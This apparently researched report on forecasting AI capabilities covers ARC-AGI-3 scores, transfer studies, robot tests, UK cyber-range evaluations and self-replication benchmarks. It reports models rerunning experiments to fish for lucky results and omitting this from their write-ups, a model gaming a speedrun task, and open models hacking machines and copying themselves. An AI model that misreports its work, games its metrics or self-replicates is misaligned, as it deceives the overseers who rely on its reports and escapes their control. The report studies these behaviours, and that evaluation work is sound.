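If each new generation of models halved the number of actions needed, the score would rise from 0% to 100% in three generations, with three quarters of the gain in the last. Sudden changes in ARC-AGI-3 scores are therefore partly due to the scale. ARC Prize says it squares the score because a linear one would give half marks to a model that needed twice as many actions as a person, which would not distinguish mediocre play from good play clearly enough.

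The human baseline has also drawn criticism. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%". A forum user, momom2, describes this as "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result. ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of about ten members of the public finished it. The baseline for each level is the median among those who completed that level, so people who gave up do not affect it.

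The accusation goes too far, since ARC Prize published its rules and data, and people can solve every game. But the slogan is misleading. In the data on the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%, so a model that scores 40% is close to an average first-time player.

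### The results of 2026

ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private games. Since September it has used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, a Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features for preserving the model's reasoning and summarising a long history.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's own harness | Developer's adapter |
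|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The launch announcement gave frontier AI's score as 0.26%. The 0.5% figure comes from the April version of the technical report, published after ARC Prize had changed its baseline from the second-best human player to the median player.

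GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. In the Standard harness, the run at the highest reasoning setting cost about $26,000, compared with about $48,000 at medium, because a model that reasons longer needs fewer moves.

The scores in the last three rows of the Standard column come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on these scores but behind it on the adapter scores. Faisal also reports the results of the year's public competition, in which teams had to submit open-source systems that ran offline. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the grid puzzles, the winning score rose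 from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that scored 75.56% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using only one graphics card for nine hours. The agent tries a few moves at a time and records in files which rules it has confirmed, which guesses it has ruled out and which scripts it can reuse. It does no training on the games it is tested on. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

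### Did the harness restore memory or supply the answers?

OpenAI tested whether lost memory explained GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score by switching on two general settings. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarised old history instead of discarding it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that it avoids developer-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

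OpenAI has the better argument about what the low score measured. Neither setting contains any information about the games. ARC Prize aims to test people and models under the same procedure, and people keep their train of thought from one move to the next. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is even stronger evidence because it came from non-public games, whose solutions could not have been built into a harness.

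Missing memory only partly explains the low scores. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for an average person. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's own harness, eight times its predecessor's result, so the models themselves had improved a great deal.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) takes the opposite view, that the software around the model (the harness) produced part of the score. The best evidence for this view comes from harnesses that people designed after seeing some of the games. In the technical report, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game and left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concludes that such scores partly measure the intelligence of the harness's designers. To demonstrate the problem, it released a "harness"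 that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 completed all 183 public levels and wrote manuals for the games. A weaker model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96.42% using those manuals. The second score measures how well a model follows instructions another model worked out, which is useful but isn't adaptation.

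It therefore matters whether a harness contains knowledge of the games or only lets the model keep what it learns about them. The developers' adapters do the latter, and the first reading fits them well. Results on public games are harder to interpret. Zeng, Wang and colleagues got frontier models to about 99% on these games with their own harness and without changing the models. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reached 99.95% with a harness that logs the result of every move for the model to consult. Keeping a log is a general technique, but a score on public games can't show how much of a harness's design was fitted to them. The competition is more informative because its final games are hidden, and the winner's score of 72.56% suggests that much of the benefit of a good harness carries over to unfamiliar games.

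It isn't clear whether the public games are easier. The technical report describes them as materially easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games in the official harness, which fits the technical report's description.

Noqta, a technology company, argues that no harness is neutral, since every choice about memory or tools favours some models over others. This is probably right, and is a reason to report both scores, as ARC Prize now does. The Standard score is also useful in itself because it depends partly on how well a model writes notes for itself, and a system that had copied itself to a new computer might have little besides such notes to work from when it restarted.

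### What a forecaster could have concluded

ARC Prize designs each version of its benchmark around what current models cannot do, so a new version will almost always start near zero. At the launch in March, models scored below 1%, which seemed to suggest that they were far from coping with unfamiliar situations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey written shortly before, had already concluded from a preview that even systems good at static puzzles lacked the autonomous learning abilities central to human intelligence. That conclusion fairly described how models performed in the official harness but, given how the benchmark is designed, did not indicate how long the gap would last.

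The series' history was a reason to expect a jump. In December 2024 Chollet wrote, as quoted by Willison (2024), that ARC-AGI-1 had taken four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. (OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.) Models took about five years to pass 85% on the first version, at most 15 months on the second and just over five months on the third. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, a forecaster knew only the first of these intervals and part of the second, but scores on the second version were already rising faster than they had on the first.

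The forum thread *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* reports the score of a system that played the public games with a specialised harness. ARC Prize cautions against treating such scores as progress towards AGI, for the reasons already given. One user in the thread replied that a harness that was merely overfitted would score poorly on hidden games. Testing on hidden games is better for forecasting danger, because the danger depends on how well an attacker's harness would cope with situations its designers hadn't seen.

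By late July the official scores had begun to show a trend, but the forecast depended on which curve was fitted. A straight line from 0.5% at the launch to Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on 24 July would have reached 40% in early September and 100% in May 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points gives 66% for early September, close to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness, but 96% for early November, when the best Standard score was 81.2%. Two points are a poor basis for any forecast, and neither curve would have predicted 99.9% in September, because that score required a different harness as well as a better model.

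ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by date, lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.95% for GPT-6 without naming the harness. The first score came from the official harness, and the last matches the adapter result. Anyone who fits a curve to these scores will mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

ARC Prize argues that the test is a guide to the future because earlier versions "predicted and tracked" breakthroughs such as reasoning models and coding agents. According to the technical report, ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to identify precisely when this kind of reasoning arrived. That is a real achievement, but the benchmark detected the advance rather than predicting it, since o3 already existed when its score appeared and the preceding years of low scores gave no indication of the date. A low score also did not mean that dangerous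 abilities were far off. The best score on ARC-AGI-3's official leaderboard was still below 1% in April 2026, when a model first completed the AI Security Institute's attack on a small simulated network.

Since September, a forecaster can conclude that the best models learn small, rule-bound worlds about as efficiently as a capable person. The Standard scores still have some room to measure further improvement, but the adapter scores have none. The adapter scores have run out of room partly because the cap on each level limits the credit a model gets for outperforming people.

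Faisal reports that ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require models to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Its first scores will probably be close to zero as well. A forecaster would learn more from the share of levels that models complete, the number of actions they need and the best result with any harness on hidden tasks, since all of these can improve while the headline score barely moves.

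## Generalist agents and experiments on transfer

Anyone who uses a model's scores in mathematics or programming to forecast its ability to attack networks is assuming *transfer*, meaning that skill gained on one kind of task improves performance on another. High scores on both tasks don't establish transfer, because the developer may have trained the model on both. The clean test is to train a model on only one task and measure how much it improves on another. Outsiders can rarely do this with a leading model, so much of the evidence comes from tasks that were probably not in its training data.

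### Agents built to be general

DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was an early attempt to make one system do a wide range of tasks. A single neural network played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It learned mainly by imitating recorded examples, many of them from expert programs that each specialised in one task. It reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks.

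DeepMind also held back four tasks from Gato's training and later gave it a limited number of demonstrations of each. The earlier training helped with some of them, but not with an Atari boxing game. Most of Gato's breadth came from training examples rather than from an ability to generalize, a distinction Chollet draws, and the range of tasks it could do was a poor predictor of how well it would do on a new one.

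SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, starts from the language model Gemini instead of learning everything from recordings of play. It watches the screen of a three-dimensional video game, follows instructions and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came much closer to human performance. It also completed tasks in games it had not trained on, such as ASKA, a survival game about Vikings. This is better evidence of transfer than anything Gato achieved, but the new games share a lot with the old ones, since the player still walks, gathers and builds with much the same controls.

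### Language models that control robots

Controlling a robot body is a much bigger change for a model that learned mostly from text, code and images. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 on ten household and industrial tasks. The G1 is a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

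For each task, a model first got five practice episodes, each in a new scene. It could carry only its notes and code into the ten scored episodes, each of which started fresh with a different room, lighting, layout and task details. A model could earn partial credit, so the overall score is higher than the share of episodes it completed.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Episodes completed, out of 100 |
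|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Results varied widely across tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. GPT-6.2 Astra was also perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But in 90 episodes, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

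How a model is connected to a robot also affects how much skill appears to transfer. In earlier experiments, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a previously trained controller. In that setup, the language model made the plan and the controller moved the robot. Both count when forecasting what the whole system can do, but only the planning is evidence that the model's own skills transferred.

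Tests on real robots show a similar mixture of rapid progress and gaps. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models operated two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2%. The newer model could tie a knot in a rope and unfold a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in 143 valid attempts.

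*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, ranks two general-purpose language models above every system designed specifically to control robots. It also reports that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra arrived with a jump in spatial reasoning and computer use. It could build three-dimensional models of a house or a car's transmission, and the following week an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Transfer from spatial reasoning could plausibly explain its ability to control the arm. But the employee works on robotics at OpenAI, so the company may well have had robot data to train on, and the timing alone doesn't rule out that explanation.

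### What reinforcement learning on mathematics does elsewhere

Researchers can run cleaner experiments on open models because they can choose the training data. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) first compared more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, programming, planning and following instructions. In most of the models that had become good at mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other fields.

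Those models differed in many ways besides their mathematics training, so the researchers trained versions of a single model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The versions trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general ability. Models with the same mathematics score can therefore have quite different abilities in other fields, depending on how developers trained them.

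Transfer also depends on the field. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers from six fields. Training on other fields readily improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text. Logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables are rarer in that text, and models needed training in each of these fields to improve at it.

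One interpretation is that reinforcement learning makes a model better at using skills it has already partly learned. If this also holds for the much larger models of 2026, mathematics training should help more with writing exploits, which programmers discuss at length online, than with staying hidden in a live network, which is less documented publicly. Neither study tested this, and both relied largely on tasks with clear answers.

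Evidence about the leading models is less controlled but gives fair support to transfer between similar tasks. Epoch AI reports that on MirrorCode, the test of rebuilding whole programs, these models do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Epoch is less sure how far the gains extend to work that is hard to check. It thinks models may have passed a threshold and now improve at everything at once, but it offers no experiment that would settle this.

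### From checkable problems to new research

AI research is a good place to look for the limit, because it combines programming, which models have been trained on heavily, with decisions that no program can grade. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which a model has to invent a training method as good as one that people recently published.

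The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Epoch AI gave each of them 3,000 hours of time on graphics processors, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. The models had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide what to try next. Epoch AI then expressed each model's improvement as a share of the improvement from SDPO:

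$$\text{share of human gain} = \frac{\text{model's method} - \text{existing method}}{\text{SDPO} - \text{existing method}}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading. But its method slowed training considerably, and the share dropped to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded improvements outside the task. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods available to the model. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

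The models' own reports made the results look better than they were. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments to get a good score by chance. If a useless method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average look like an improvement of about 1.5 points. Fable 5 wrote while working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups also described ineffective mechanisms at length and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on.

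Epoch AI could separate having the idea from carrying it out by testing newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, so lacking a good idea can't fully explain why models fall short. However, InnovationEval has so far used only one human innovation, which may be unusually hard or easy to reproduce.

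Performance is very different when the goal is a single number. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one graphics processor. Fable 5 beat the best known solution but, as the title indicates, also gamed the task.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied work that is harder to check. They gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional money for experiments, and open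 web access.

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

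The authors clearly rejected the research, giving the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents went wrong afterwards. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data. When they all failed, it concluded that the whole approach couldn't work, which Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called "a huge leap".

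AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol, in its developer's harness, used up its budget in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused, but had many of the same problems.

The study's results warrant caution. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The sample was only two papers, and stronger models have since come out. Even so, only a strong bias could turn a good paper into a 1 out of 6, and the team released the reviews so that others can judge them.

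Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. One possible reason for the difference is that the agents in InnovationEval were trying to raise a score, while those in the Kirgis study had to satisfy a reader. If so, honesty may not transfer reliably between kinds of work either, although the studies used different models and tasks.

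The AI reviews may matter more than the rejected papers. If a model can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers could use its reviews as a reward in training, and open-ended research would become more like mathematics in this respect. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. A useful next experiment would test whether AI reviewers can tell good unpublished papers from bad ones.

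These results fit METR's finding that models were weaker at judgment than at checkable tasks, and the results of Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and the best two averaged 65% of the marks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that even the two models with the highest ECI scores did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, which is as much a problem for breadth measures as for depth benchmarks.

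### Learning from repeated attempts

A model that initially lacks a skill might acquire it by practising. This would be a more general kind of transfer, since the model would transfer a way of learning rather than the skill itself. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a long, card-based board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* sets out the current rules. A model plays the opening part of the game ten times and can keep notes. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and the better of the last two gives the score, out of 21 objectives. To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch AI also runs the model with only two playthroughs, both scored:

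$$\text{learning score} = \text{best score after practice} - \text{best score without practice}$$

A model that reaches 12 objectives after practice and 7 without it has a learning score of 5. A model that reaches 12 both times has a score of 0, because it learned nothing useful from practice.

Epoch AI published the first results in July in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). The models' scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. Their main tactical problem was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and so shortens the game. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards a round to fatigue, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck can double the best achievable score. A guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though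 a more detailed guide later helped more.

In an outside audit that month, Generality Labs argued that the test's set-up held the models back. It also found that the models left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch AI accepted that better software might improve the models' performance, but chose not to force them to reorganise their notes, because keeping useful notes is part of what it wants to measure.

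The pattern seen in July no longer held by October, when Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting and other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

The comparison with people is rough and probably overstates human learning relative to the models'. Epoch AI measured human learning by subtracting each player's score in the first two playthroughs from their score in the final two. The players knew that the early games didn't count, so they may have held back a little, whereas the models were told in their no-practice runs to score as high as possible at once. The human average is also uncertain because it includes only 13 people's results.

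GPT-6 Astra had already achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to Epoch AI, which then banned the card. The best human player had used the same card. The ban makes sense in a test of general learning, but the earlier result still matters for forecasting danger, because an attacker needs only one trick that works, and defenders can't block it on a real network until they know about it.

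The gains from practice matter for safety tests too. In July, if a model failed in its first two tries to break into a simulated network, its tester had some reason to think that eight more tries with notes wouldn't change much. That assumption now needs checking, and the natural way is to copy EBR-bench's design and give the model practice runs on similar networks before the scored run.

### What a peak in one field can forecast

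The model that leads in one technical field may not lead in a closely related one. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The gap is small and both models are very good at programming, so a mathematics score would still have predicted roughly the right level of software ability, but ranking the models by mathematics would have put the wrong one first.

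The predictions get worse as the work becomes less like mathematics. Better peak performance in mathematics or programming is good evidence that models will soon handle other problems where they can test an answer and try again, including many they never trained on. It is weak evidence that they can decide which problem is worth solving, recognize when to abandon a plan, or perform physical tasks such as loading a washing machine.

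Some dangerous tasks consist mostly of the first kind of work. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could operate rented computers, recover from crashes and collect reviews by email, and a system copying itself to a new machine would need similar skills. The rejection of the agents' papers is therefore weak evidence that they couldn't replicate, although a rogue system would also have to obtain money and accounts, which people supplied in the study. The rejections are much stronger evidence that the agents couldn't fully automate AI research.

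The robot results suggest that there is no fixed delay between a mathematical breakthrough and the spread of skill to other tasks that forecasters could use to predict when it will spread. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks from August 2025 to August 2026, though models improved enormously at mathematics that year. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds on those tasks, measured against an older robot model, rose 21-fold. A forecaster who had estimated the delay from the flat year would have expected a long wait, when the rise was only weeks away.

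## Direct tests of dangerous autonomous capability

Forecasters can test hacking directly instead of guessing how well skill in mathematics transfers to it. In a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, testers give a model a harmful task, such as taking over a simulated company network, and see whether it succeeds. This removes much of the doubt about what a score means, but such a test may show nothing until a model already has the capability.

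### How these tests differ from benchmarks

General benchmarks compare models, so their designers usually want every model to have the same harness and budget. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular harmful thing at all, so testers look for its best performance. They may switch off its safeguards, improve its harness or allow it many attempts, as a determined attacker would. One clear success establishes the capability under those conditions, but a failure is convincing evidence that the model lacks the capability only if the testers tried hard to elicit it.

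These tests can also be slow to build. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest simulated network. Developers can run a programming benchmark on every new version of a model, so they may be tempted to use its scores to decide when direct tests are necessary.

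Developers set out such decisions in their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They wanted each framework to contain "if-then" rules, which require a developer to have specified protections in place once a model reaches a specified level of danger. Few developers define these levels precisely. Eight of the 12 frameworks scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without quantifying them.

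### A programming score as a trigger

One rule in the review does set a numerical threshold. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, tests its models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Its AGI Readiness Policy requires full dangerous-capability evaluations once a model scores above 50%.

The rule assumes that a model must be fairly good at programming before it can be dangerous. This applies the bottleneck model, in which a low enough programming score rules out any harm that requires programming. The assumption is reasonable for hacking and for automating AI research. It is poor for harms that need little programming, such as manipulating people, which a model with a programming score of 40% might be able to do. A better harness could also make a model dangerous after its developer had tested it and found it below the threshold.

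A score of 51% triggers testing under the rule, but it is not itself evidence of danger. A trigger like this should be set well below the level at which anyone expects danger, because leaving a dangerous model untested is worse than running some unnecessary tests.

The trigger also stops being useful once a company's models have passed it, because later models will nearly always pass it too. Some developers have rules that require repeated testing. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic ties its evaluations both to fixed intervals and to changes in computing power, while the South Korean company Naver tests every three months or when performance increases sixfold. If Naver measured performance by time horizon, a sixfold increase would take about nine months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, so the three-month check would come first. With regular checks, nobody has to pick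 the right benchmark in advance.

Meta's framework relies on a test of a narrower skill. One outcome it aims to prevent is an AI carrying out every step of taking over a company network that follows best security practice. Its example of an ability that could make this possible is professional-level performance on complex *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a hacker exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden data. British government tests show how much success at such challenges can differ from success at a whole attack.

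### The UK's simulated networks

AISI uses both kinds of test. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time. These tasks test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

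AISI tests the whole sequence on simulated networks that it builds, called *cyber ranges*. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat one of them, a small network called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that network, so the result is only weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

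Partial progress gave some warning before any model completed The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had never completed it but averaged 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. If all the steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would complete the attack in about 22% of runs and would have only about a 9% chance of failing ten runs out of ten. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its runs, so the later steps are probably harder, and a forecaster who extrapolated the average number of steps would tend to expect a complete attack too early.

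Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the two ranges. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family. A newer version of Mythos Preview then solved both ranges, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Zero Energy is the hardest range and the first without a planted way in. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

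| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
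| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Small samples limit some of these comparisons. With ten runs each, a rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because a model that succeeds in all 12 runs very probably has a true success rate above 75% under the same conditions.

Those conditions favoured the models, which had their cyber safeguards disabled, a head start from a setup error and no security team to face. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that results obtained without safeguards don't describe performance in public use. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that the software lacked the latest security updates. The network's machines did have automated protection.

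The network was also unusual because it was small, had no real users and did not rely on outside cloud services, which most organisations use. It lacked the old systems that build up in a real company, and AISI set only one narrow goal. Some of these differences may have made the test easier than attacking a real network, but the lack of old systems may have made it harder, because forgotten systems often make a real network easier to attack. AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

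But the favourable conditions can't easily explain the difference between the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had them too. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra, which appeared less than two months later, solved every run that finished. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin. A forecaster who tracked only whether models solved Zero Energy would have had no warning that the next generation would succeed.

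The improvement between the same two models was more gradual on a test with many separate challenges than on Zero Energy, where the success rate rose from zero to 100%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so the suite can still measure improvement.

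Testers can still measure some improvement on a range that models always solve if they record time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These figures matter for risk because attackers can try a cheaper attack against more targets. They don't show how the leading companies' models compare, since the AI Security Institute has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models.

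OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for hacking ability, and AISI said its own results support this rating, according to Constantin. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, the company committed to halting further development at critical thresholds, but it launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same time as it gave the model this rating. OpenAI may have revised the framework since 2025 or considered its safeguards sufficient, so the launch doesn't show that it broke a commitment. Still, forecasters can't assume that a developer will withhold a model because it has crossed a threshold.

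### Replication, one stage at a time

RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark, breaks replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them on other computers and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families, counting a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

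Ten attempts make a large difference. If $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

A model scores 50% on this measure when $p$ is about 7%. Suppose replication required one task from each of the four areas, and the model scored exactly 50% on each. With ten attempts at each stage, it would complete all four about 6% of the time. With one attempt at each, it would succeed about once in 50,000 tries. The success rate for real replication would fall between these two figures, since some stages allow retries but a model that is noticed usually can't try again.

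RepliBench scores these skills separately and doesn't test whether a model can combine them. In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested a combination by telling a model to break into a computer, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the copy. They counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests. The following results are for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and exclude runs in which the model refused.

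| Model | Gained full control of the target | Produced a working copy | Share of break-ins that led to a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% | 57% |

Hacking skill was a poor predictor of the final result in these tests. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the best at breaking in, but Qwen3.6-27B produced working copies about two and a half times as often because it was better at the second stage. In Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's runs, success fell most when one agent handed the job to another, which often failed to find the files it was supposed to copy.

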